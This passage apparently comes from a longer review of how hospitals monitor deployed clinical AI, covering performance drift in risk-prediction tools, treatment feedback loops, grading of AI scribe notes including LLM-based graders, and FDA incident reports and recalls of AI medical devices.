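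### Missing data as an early warning

Kopanitsa's study of four tools at a medical centre in St Petersburg is the best evidence on which signals change first. Each table cell for AUROC and calibration slope gives the values before go-live, in the first six months after it, and later.

| Tool | AUROC | Calibration slope | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
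| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnostic aid in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| 30-day risk calculated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 1–4 weeks |

As with the deterioration tool, the sepsis tool's calibration slipped first. But the scan-based tool lost 0.03 of AUROC in the first six months, while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1, and its total AUROC loss was the largest of the four. A hospital that followed the study's headline finding and watched only calibration would have been slow to notice that this tool was failing.

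Kopanitsa then measured which changes were associated with the loss of calibration. The results are standardised coefficients, which give the difference in calibration slope, in standard deviations, when an indicator was one standard deviation higher.

| Indicator | Deterioration | Sepsis | Diagnostic aid | Scan-based risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
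| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in how common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

None of the demographic coefficients was distinguishable from zero. Kopanitsa pooled the tools repeatedly, leaving out a different one each time. In these analyses, the data-flow measures explained an additional 21% to 28% of the variation in calibration, compared with 5% to 7% for the patient measures. In the deterioration and sepsis tools, the most frequently missing inputs were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and form fields that staff had not yet filled in.

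These associations come from one centre, and any two measures that worsen steadily over two years will tend to correlate, although the pooled analysis reduced this risk by adjusting for time. A more serious limitation for a hospital that wants to copy the method is that the results do not include a false alarm rate, meaning how often missing data rose while calibration held up. Kopanitsa reports that the data problems appeared before or alongside the loss of performance, so they may sometimes have given no early warning. Missing data can certainly be measured sooner than performance, because the hospital can count a missing blood result as soon as the software runs but may wait two months to learn whether an outpatient's diagnosis was right.

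### What staff do with the output

Records of overrides and ignored alerts may not reveal a failing tool, even though nurses and doctors see its mistakes. In Kopanitsa's study, the rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear association with calibration in either of the two tools that recorded it. A nurse who sees a handful of alerts a week can hardly tell that a predicted risk of 30% now corresponds to an actual risk of 22%.

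Agreement between risk scores and staff actions is just as hard to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a framework from researchers at UC San Diego, notes that a close match can mean staff rely on the tool appropriately or too much. A sudden change in use is more informative. If one ward's override rate doubles in a month while the others' stay level, somebody should go to the ward and ask why. When a tool generates text, staff edits are another record of how they use it, and the text needs its own checks.

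### Measuring accuracy on live patients

A silent trial gives a fairer baseline for accuracy checks than past records do. At Stanford, a team silently ran 12 models that predict laboratory results, and *DEPLOYR* reports that their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower on live data than on past records. A hospital that uses figures from past records as its baseline will therefore see apparent drift from the first week.

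Hospitals also need enough cases to detect a decline in performance. Suppose a tool's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, falls from 25% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, the hospital needs about 130 alerts with known outcomes. At 20 alerts a week, that takes six or seven weeks, plus the wait for the diagnoses.

Missed cases take much longer to find because they are among the patients the tool did not flag. If 5% of head scans show bleeding and the software has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a radiologist would have to reread about 180 unflagged scans to find one missed bleed. Instead, a department can compare the software's output with the reports its radiologists already write. El Arab and colleagues describe a service that found missed cases without a separate audit because consultants gave cases a second read and staff tracked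 patients who came back.

### Why a working tool looks worse

Checking an alert against what happened next is difficult because staff act on the alert. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A doctor sees the prediction and gives fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records.

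Suppose a tool scores 2,000 patients and flags 400, of whom 100 would deteriorate under usual care. Another 50 deteriorate without an alert. After go-live, staff respond to the alerts and prevent 40 of the 100 cases.

| | Without any response to alerts | As measured after go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 100 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| PPV | 25% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 100 of 150 (67%) | 60 of 110 (55%) |
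| Unflagged patients who stay well | 1,550 of 1,600 (97%) | 1,550 of 1,600 (97%) |

The model is as good as it was, and 40 patients are better off, but the monitoring report makes the tool appear to be getting worse. Its figures fall further as staff respond more effectively. If a committee reacted by retiring the tool, the benefit to patients like these 40 would be lost. Retraining the model on the new records could also do harm, because it would learn that such patients seldom deteriorate and would stop flagging them.

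In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) added simulated treatments to data from a real model. The model's AUROC dropped considerably as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although its predictions had not changed.

This makes the results from St Petersburg harder to interpret. Calibration fell furthest in the deterioration and sepsis tools, the two that sent staff an alert or a list of patients to review. A slope below 1 can mean that patients with high scores fell ill less often than predicted, as would happen if prevention worked. Prevention probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since the two tools without alerts also lost calibration. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem in general terms but did not measure how much of the decline it caused.

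The distortion can also flatter a tool, as when a live sepsis alert prompts the culture order that makes the case count as sepsis.

### Remedies and what they cost

The cleanest remedy is to withhold the alerts from a random share of patients and measure accuracy in that group alone. Ansari and colleagues object that this puts patients at risk once staff depend on the tool. The estimate is also imprecise unless the group is large. In the example, withholding a tenth of the alerts would leave 40 flagged patients without a warning. Ten of them would deteriorate, including four whose deterioration staff would have prevented if alerted. The hospital could conclude only that the true PPV was between about 13% and 41%, a range that includes the misleading 15%.

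A hospital can track patient outcomes without judging whether each alert was right, but outcomes depend on more than the model. If deaths do not fall, the model may be poor, staff may distrust it, or the disease may have no good treatment. A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show whether a drop in deaths came from the model or from something else that changed over the same period.

Some researchers have suggested adding treatment to the model as an input. Ansari and colleagues think this can make the predictions worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so a model trained on past records tends to learn that treatment is associated with bad outcomes. It then raises a patient's predicted risk just when treatment has lowered the actual risk.

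Their own proposal is to estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back:

true PPV = measured PPV + (cases prevented ÷ alerts)

To estimate the prevented cases, the hospital needs to know how much more often staff give the treatment since go-live and how much the treatment lowers a patient's risk. In the simplest case, the effect is the same for everyone treated. If the share of patients treated has risen from 10% to 20%, and treatment lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, the alerts have prevented

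2,000 × (0.20 − 0.10) × 0.20 = 40 cases

and the corrected PPV is 15% + 40 ÷ 400 = 25%.

The method's weak point is that it relies on the hospital's estimate of the treatment effect. An estimate of 10 percentage points gives a corrected PPV of 20%, while an estimate of 30 points gives 30%. Estimating the effect from records is difficult for the same reason that treatment makes a bad input, and no test can prove that the analysts have adjusted for everything that matters. The method worked well in simulations, but Ansari and colleagues have not tried it on a tool in use. It also covers only tools that make one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

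A simpler option may be to track the share of unflagged patients who stay well, shown in the last row of the example's table. Ansari and colleagues show that this share is not distorted if staff see only the alerts and not the scores behind them, so a hospital can track it without any correction. A rise in deterioration among unflagged patients would be a real warning, though it could also mean that sicker patients were coming in.

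### Acting on a signal

A warning is useful only if someone has to respond to it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* points out that researchers have not settled which measurements should trigger action. Reports also differ on how often anyone is responsible for responding. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) described a review of 12 deployment studies. None reported a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing.

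Yesil overstates the finding by concluding that oversight after launch was "entirely absent". The review is better evidence that researchers seldom describe oversight than that hospitals have none, since a paper about a launch may not cover arrangements the hospital made later. Mayo has a formal mechanism for this oversight, with yearly reviews that include users' feedback, and 58% of US hospitals with predictive models reported in 2024 that they monitored most or all of them. The post also omits the review's title and authors, so readers cannot check how it chose the 12 studies or what it counted as formal.

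The hospital should first find the cause. If a laboratory feed has failed, the hospital should repair it and leave the model unchanged. If it adjusts the scores to suit incomplete data, it will have to adjust them again once the feed is working.

If the inputs are sound and the risks are wrong, the hospital or the developer can recalibrate. A standard method converts each risk to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not, and then fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent outcomes:

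log-odds of new risk = a + b × log-odds of old risk

If *b* is 0.71, the deterioration tool's later calibration slope, and *a* is set to zero for simplicity, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 73% and one of 5% becomes 11%. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. Recalibration would therefore have done little for the scan-based tool in St Petersburg, whose main problem was that it ranked patients less well than before. When a tool's alerts improve outcomes, recalibrating on those outcomes would also lower the scores of the patients who benefit.

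Changing the alert threshold is quicker and doesn't require access to the model, so it is often the only adjustment a vendor's customer can make. It can restore a tolerable number of alerts or an acceptable sensitivity, but seldom both if the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk.

Pausing a tool makes sense when its errors could hurt patients and nobody yet knows the cause. The UC San Diego framework lists temporary suspension and narrowing the tool's scope as possible responses. Mayo paused its artery tool only for large scans and kept running it on the scans it could handle. This was possible because specialists could still do the work by hand. A ward that has replaced its older warning score with an algorithm has no backup, so before the tool goes live, the hospital should decide what staff will do if it is paused.

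Health systems should retire some tools permanently. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* lists the usual reasons: irreparable deterioration in performance, a better model, changed business needs, or a change in clinical practice that makes the prediction pointless. Mayo retired its prostate tool because another model could do the same job. Removing it freed computing capacity and kept staff from confusing the two. The decision was easy because the tool was already producing nothing.

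### When the vendor updates the software

An update can correct drift or introduce a new fault, and in either case the hospital's earlier tests don't cover the new version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating each update as a formal change, with acceptance criteria written in advance, documented approval and a way to return to the old version. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds that the hospital should keep its own record of which version is running, separate from the vendor's, and retest in proportion to the change. A quick check is enough for a new colour scheme, but a retrained model needs another local validation or a period of running silently alongside the old one.

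Monitoring has to start again too, because limits and reference scores from the old version no longer apply. A chart that spans both versions will signal constantly or, if its limits are wide enough to cover both, hardly ever. Building a new baseline takes time. Detecting a fall in PPV from 25% to 15% requires 130 alerts, which a tool with 20 alerts a week would produce in under two months. If the vendor updated the tool twice a year, that would leave several months of useful monitoring for each version. At two alerts a week, the hospital would need 15 months, and the vendor would have updated the tool twice by then.

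The same applies to the hospital's own changes, such as the two that disconnected Mayo's tools. Cook and colleagues now want the scanner technologists and medical physicists who might change a scan's labels to be involved from the start. A quick message from a technologist before renaming the series would have kept the nerve-pathway tool running.

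## How hospitals test tools that write text

When a vendor updates a risk score, the hospital can rerun its local validation and compare the old and new AUROCs. It has no such figure for AI scribes or for tools that summarise charts or draft replies to patients' messages. Two doctors who saw the same patient would write different notes, and both could be good.

A doctor's note from the same visit is an obvious but unreliable answer key, because a scribe that recorded the visit correctly would lose marks wherever the doctor had not done so. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the visits. By their strict standard, every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of about 11 such differences per note in one collection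 and seven in the other.

Another shortcut is to score two texts by how many words they share. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, explain that such scores correlate poorly with clinicians' ratings. For example, "the patient has diabetes" and "the patient has no diabetes" share nearly every word but have opposite meanings.

The vendor can also change the model behind the tool at any time. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) warn that UW Health in Wisconsin has no control over updates to its AI scribe and gets no notice of them, so the scribe may work differently in week 15 than in week 2. Finally, a clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it, so a hospital has to find out both how often drafts contain errors and how often those errors remain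 in the signed record.

### Grading a sample by hand

The most direct method is to ask clinicians to read some drafts and record the errors. UC Davis Health, an academic centre in California, did this in a two-month pilot in 2024, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and graded 356 of the drafts. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, defines four kinds of error:

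- **Omission:** the draft leaves out something the doctor would have recorded.
- **Hallucination:** the draft contains something that nobody said.
- **Accidental inclusion:** the draft distorts something that was said, or attributes it to the wrong person.
- **Bias:** the draft includes or omits something in a way that could lead to unfair treatment.

The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Recording an irrelevant detail was a 1. Wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes was a 4, and wrongly telling a patient to continue the current dose of a diabetes drug was a 5.

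| Error | Drafts affected, out of 356 | Rated 4 or 5 | Share of these errors rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 50% |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common error. Hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious, though the numbers are small.

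Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to grade each draft, which makes the method practical. They were fast partly because they graded their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later. A doctor who has forgotten a patient's remark won't notice that it's missing from the draft, so the true omission rate was probably higher than 18%. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe, and most graded fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

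UC Davis combined the ratings into a quality score from 0 to 4, subtracting 0.2 points for each level of severity. A draft with one error at the highest severity still scores 3. Eleven drafts scored below 3, fewer than the 19 with serious errors, so a committee should look at the number of serious errors before the score.

Hand grading has found much higher error rates in chart summaries. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency department visits. Reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, though they rated the average potential for harm as low. GPT-4 is an old model, so these rates may not apply to current products. Differences in grading may also contribute to the gap between 42% and UC Davis's 11.5%.

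### How the standard changes the error rate

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much an error rate depends on the reviewer's instructions. The researchers, from the AI company Composo, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, a mixture of research recordings and scripted scenarios. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for possible errors, then tried to refute each one in two further reviews. They confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of notes.

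The researchers then reviewed a sample again with different instructions. The main reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors when instructed to reject any that it could reasonably defend, and 79.0% with a looser instruction. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

The 31.3% figure is conservative. A physician on the team checked 21 confirmed errors without knowing which candidates had been confirmed and agreed with 20, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. But the physician also judged all nine rejected candidates in the same test to be real errors. However, the scribes had no access to a patient record, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding such errors, the rate was 24.8%.

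A hospital therefore can't compare its own error rate with a vendor's unless it knows what the vendor's reviewers counted as errors. To choose between two scribes, it should run both on the same visits and have the same people grade the notes. The results suggest that graders should first check allergies and medication, where errors were concentrated, and physical examinations, which two of the three scribes wrote up in notes of telephone calls.

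### Rating scales and agreement between raters

A rating scale is meant to make graders more consistent. With the best-known scale, the PDQI-9, graders score a note on nine qualities, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Doctors used it before AI scribes existed, and it has no specific item for hallucinations. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a version for AI chart summaries, the PDSQI-9, which its developers tested on nearly 800 summaries. With this version, graders look for hallucinations when they score accuracy and for omissions when they score thoroughness. They also check whether the text cites its sources and whether it contains stigmatising language.

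Agreement between raters varies widely. For the PDSQI-9, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.867. For the older scale, Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes. The correlation between their scores was 0.07, so one rater's score was almost useless for predicting the other's. A hospital should have two people independently grade the same few dozen notes before it relies on any scale.

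The choice of comparison notes also matters. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of each of five simulated visits, and six raters scored every note without knowing who wrote it, according to NEJM Clinician. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower, especially for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. But *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* found the opposite in 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic. The AI notes averaged 37.1 points out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, although the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy.

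Eighteen pairs are too few to settle the matter. But the clinic's doctors wrote ordinary notes, while those in the veterans' study worked from a recording and knew they were writing for research. People probably write better notes under those conditions than between appointments, so the clinic's comparison may be closer to the choice a hospital faces.

Average scores can also hide dangerous mistakes, because a note that is right about everything except a drug dose may still earn 4 out of 5 for accuracy. UW Health scored 7,966 randomly sampled notes on the PDSQI-9 and found averages of 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Readers can't tell from those averages how many notes contained a dangerous mistake.

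### A second model as the grader

Clinicians took about ten minutes to grade each summary on the PDSQI-9. At that rate, 7,966 notes would take more than 1,300 hours, so UW Health used a language model, the kind of AI that writes the notes in the first place. The method has three steps:

1. The hospital gives the grading model the source material, the generated text and the scale's scoring rules, sometimes with a few graded examples.
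2. The model returns a score for each quality and its reasons.
3. Before anyone relies on the scores, staff compare them with clinicians' scores for the same texts.

Croxford and colleagues, some of whom work for Epic, took the third step with 40 chart summaries. They compared the median score from seven runs of the model with the median score from seven clinicians and found an intraclass correlation of 0.818, close to the agreement among clinicians. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians on the narrower task of classifying an AI's answers to surgical patients' questions.

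*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a less encouraging test of five grading models, in which even the best matched clinicians on only some of 11 criteria. The paper recommends validating a grader separately for each criterion, because a model that judges factual accuracy well may judge safety badly.

Fox and colleagues found that grading models detected missing facts less reliably than added or altered statements. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often each of eight grader designs gave the flawed note the lower score. Chance would give a rate of 0.5. The rates were 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. A model can check an invented symptom against the transcript, but when a symptom is missing, the note has no sentence to check.

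Rewording the instructions hardly helped. Having the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note worked better. The more sensitive of two versions wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes and caught only 36.9% of those with an omission, the kind of error that UC Davis's physicians reported most often. A hospital that uses a model for most of its grading should therefore keep clinicians checking a sample of notes for omissions. UW Health's thoroughness score also deserves less trust than its accuracy score.

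### Counting edits

The software can record how much of each draft the clinician changes, which costs the hospital almost nothing. UC Davis's vendor calculated

share of words kept = 1 − (words added, replaced or deleted ÷ words in the final note)

Among the 960 notes with usable data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. Individual physicians changed an average of between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words. The physician who averaged 1.9% may have had excellent drafts, low standards or no time to read. Heavy editing is also ambiguous, because some doctors rewrite accurate sentences in their own style.

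Trends in editing are more useful than single figures. Taylor proposes tracking both the share of heavily edited notes and the share left untouched. A sudden rise in heavy editing could mean an update made the drafts worse. A slow rise in untouched drafts could mean the drafts are improving or doctors have stopped checking them, so someone should grade a sample to find out which.

Hospitals that use software to draft replies to patients' messages also count how often staff use the drafts. At a New York health system, 75 staff used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Changing the instructions to the model raised use from 12% to 20%. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. This gave staff more to read for no benefit, a problem that an accuracy test would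 not have revealed.

Drafts may go unused for good reasons. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, found that drafts for primary care patients often had usable parts, such as expressions of respect and common next steps, but were weaker at gathering information and responding to emotion.

### Watching for unannounced changes

UW Health couldn't control its vendor's updates, so it tried to detect their effects. Every two weeks, analysts tested for unexpected changes in how long clinicians spent on notes, how much they worked after hours and how often they used the scribe. A significant change led to an investigation. Consultant360 reports that the analysts observed no drift in the software's performance.

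These measures describe what clinicians do, so they could miss a harmful update. If the scribe started leaving out allergies and nobody noticed, clinicians would spend as much time on their notes as before.

A separate audit of diagnosis codes found that the accuracy of coding documentation fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template, according to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025). Accuracy recovered after the team redesigned the template and trained users. A language model did the auditing, and its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of professional coders. That correlation doesn't rule out a constant error, such as giving every note two points too many, but a grader with such an error would still detect a fall of 44 percentage points.

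### What the randomised trials measured

The randomised trials of scribes tested whether the tools help doctors, but they provide little evidence on errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to usual care for two months. The main outcome, time spent writing notes, fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with usual care but did not change significantly with Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Scores for burnout and workload improved somewhat with both scribes.

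The trial measured accuracy by asking the physicians. On a five-point scale, they reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. One mild adverse event was reported across about 15,000 visits in which physicians used the scribes. That count includes only harm that somebody noticed and reported, so it is not an error rate.

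The UW Health trial randomised 66 clinicians to start using the scribe in one of three waves. Its two main outcomes were burnout and professional fulfilment. Clinicians became less exhausted, but their fulfilment did not rise significantly. With extreme values excluded, they also spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. The scoring of 7,966 notes was an additional check for the hospital's managers, not a planned trial outcome.

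A smaller trial, *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, compared the quality of notes from two scribes, DAX and Abridge, which 18 emergency physicians tried in turn. DAX scored 39 on a modified PDQI-9 and Abridge scored 36.5. These scores help a hospital choose between the two products, but they don't measure how often either one endangers a patient.

### What a clean sample can prove

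Suppose a hospital reviews 100 randomly chosen notes and finds no serious error. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample of *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 3%, that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The hospital therefore can't rule out a rate of about 3% with the usual 95% confidence. A handy approximation is

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of notes reviewed

If a health system produces 10,000 notes a week, a rate of 3% would mean 300 notes with serious errors weekly. The table shows how many notes reviewers would have to check without finding a serious error to rule out lower rates, and how long that would take at UC Davis's pace and at the PDSQI-9 raters' pace.

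| Notes reviewed, no serious error found | Highest plausible rate | Notes with serious errors per week | Time at 38 seconds each | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 1 hour | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 3 hours | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 11 hours | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 32 hours | 500 hours |

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the highest plausible rate doubles, and finding no serious errors in 100 notes is compatible with up to 600 bad notes a week. Faster reviews allow a larger sample but probably miss more errors, so the 38-second column overstates their benefit.

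Real samples usually contain some errors. UC Davis found serious errors in 19 of 356 drafts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 8.2% for the serious-error rate. If those drafts were typical, about 260 to 620 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts had a serious error before anyone corrected them.

Detecting a change takes even more notes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update had doubled the error rate from 5% to 10%, a hospital would need to grade about 430 notes from before the update and 430 from after it. If the vendor doesn't announce its updates, the hospital has to grade notes continuously. It can also select notes that are likely to contain errors, such as those from telephone visits or those that record medication changes. Reviewers find more errors per hour this way, but the hospital must keep the selected notes separate from the random sample, or it will overestimate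 the overall error rate.

### Clinician review as a safeguard

Vendors and hospitals rely on the clinician who signs the note to catch errors that testing misses. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But dictation errors are often easy to see because a misheard word makes nonsense of the sentence, while an AI scribe's mistakes usually read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

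In a simulation, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked primary care physicians to handle the messages. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Some physicians edited the text but left the error in. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. The experiment covered short messages about simulated patients, and a doctor who has just seen a real patient may do better.

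Fox and colleagues report that physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although several writers argue that omissions are especially hard to spot. This result may not hold for visit notes, which are longer and contain more facts to remember.

In the UC Davis pilot, nobody edited 14.9% of the drafts. If those drafts were as likely as the rest to contain a serious error, about 0.8% of all notes, or roughly 60, would have entered the record unedited with such an error. Doctors probably leave good drafts alone more often than bad ones, which would lower the figure. But the estimate leaves out drafts in which the doctor corrected something else and missed the serious error.

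More careful review would help, but it takes time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. Thorough checking reduces the time savings that justified buying the scribe.

### Errors in notes written without AI

Supporters of scribes point out that doctors' own notes contain errors too. One scribe vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care documentation. UC Davis graded only AI drafts, so it couldn't tell whether a 5% rate of serious errors in drafts would be an improvement on current notes.

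Notes drafted by an AI scribe and notes written by a doctor can also contain different kinds of errors, so they could have the same error rate without being equally risky. As a commentator told The Hospitalist, a scribe can document only what somebody says aloud, so it misses a rash that the doctor sees but doesn't mention. A doctor writing from memory would probably record the rash but might forget a remark about a new supplement.

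To find out whether an AI scribe makes its records better or worse, a hospital has to grade signed notes written with and without the scribe by the same standard, without telling graders which are which. UW Health came close when it audited diagnosis codes in 6,110 notes, half of them written with the scribe. The AI-assisted notes scored 6.87 out of 10 and the others 5.94. But the audit measured how well each note supported the billed diagnosis, so a note could score well even if it listed the patient's allergies incorrectly.

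Few published studies compare the clinical content of AI notes with that of notes written by people. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in routine use. Most measured time and satisfaction, and none made this comparison systematically.

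## Incident reports, outside audits and certification

Incident reports, product recalls and outside inspections may reveal errors that a hospital's own tests missed. These sources don't rely on the hospital's description of its testing, but an incident report depends on someone noticing that a tool went wrong.

### Reports to the FDA

US law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to report certain events involving medical devices, and the FDA keeps the reports in a public database. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023.

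A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor account for 594 of those reports (63%). Neither resembles the risk scores and scan-reading software that hospitals usually test. The paper attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but the four largest product categories in its table account for only 82%.

The number of reports alone does not show how safe a product is. A manufacturer with many reports may be unusually careful about reporting, and the database does not record how often people used the product. One system for monitoring heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

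The reports also lack basic details. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional (compared with 43% for medical devices in general), and 32% had no date (compared with 22%). The missing location matters most for an algorithm, because a fault may come from one hospital's scanner or laboratory.

### Why reports seldom identify an algorithm as the cause

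An incident report can identify an algorithm as the cause only if somebody notices a problem, knows that the algorithm's output contributed to it, and shows that the output was wrong. The last step is often impossible for a single patient. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may still be working correctly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that poor calibration appears only across a group of patients, so a report about one patient cannot record it.

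A person may have caused the wrong result described in a report. In one case, an analysis of a patient's heart came back negative, and the patient later needed urgent treatment for chest pain. The company reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts, not the software, had made the mistake. Two of the 943 reports recorded deaths. Both patients had used the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the death to it.

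Staff are also unlikely to report a tool they find useless and ignore. The database covers only medical devices, so it is the wrong place to look for faults in a sepsis score or an AI scribe that the FDA does not treat as a device.

Faults can last for years. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) cites QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. From 2009 to 2016, one English supplier's version gave some patients the wrong risk because it matched medical codes incorrectly. The error affected at least 260,000 people. Comparing the software's scores with hand-calculated ones for a sample of patients might have exposed it much sooner.

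### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault, because somebody has identified a problem that needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these, and delays or loss of function for another 44. Companies began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. A hospital that waits a year before buying a new product would avoid many of these faults, but it would also go without the tool for that year.

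*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 of them by August 2024.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
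| No information on a study | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| No adverse event report or safety notice found | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

Both studies link recalls to weak evidence at clearance. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had nearly three times the odds of recall, but they did not adjust for whether a product included hardware, which made a larger difference in Ren and colleagues' data. After adjusting for hardware, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. A committee has good reasons to ask for a clinical study, but these estimates do not clearly show that devices with one have a much lower risk of recall.

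More worryingly, the last row of the table shows that about half of the recalled devices had no matching report in the FDA database and no safety notice in any of 18 European countries. A hospital relying on those sources would have had no early warning about these devices. However, the researchers searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some records.

The most common type of problem reported for recalled devices was how people used the product (12 devices), followed by software faults (11) and wrong or unexpected output (10). A limited release on one ward might reveal that staff will misuse a tool, which a developer's test on stored scans cannot do.

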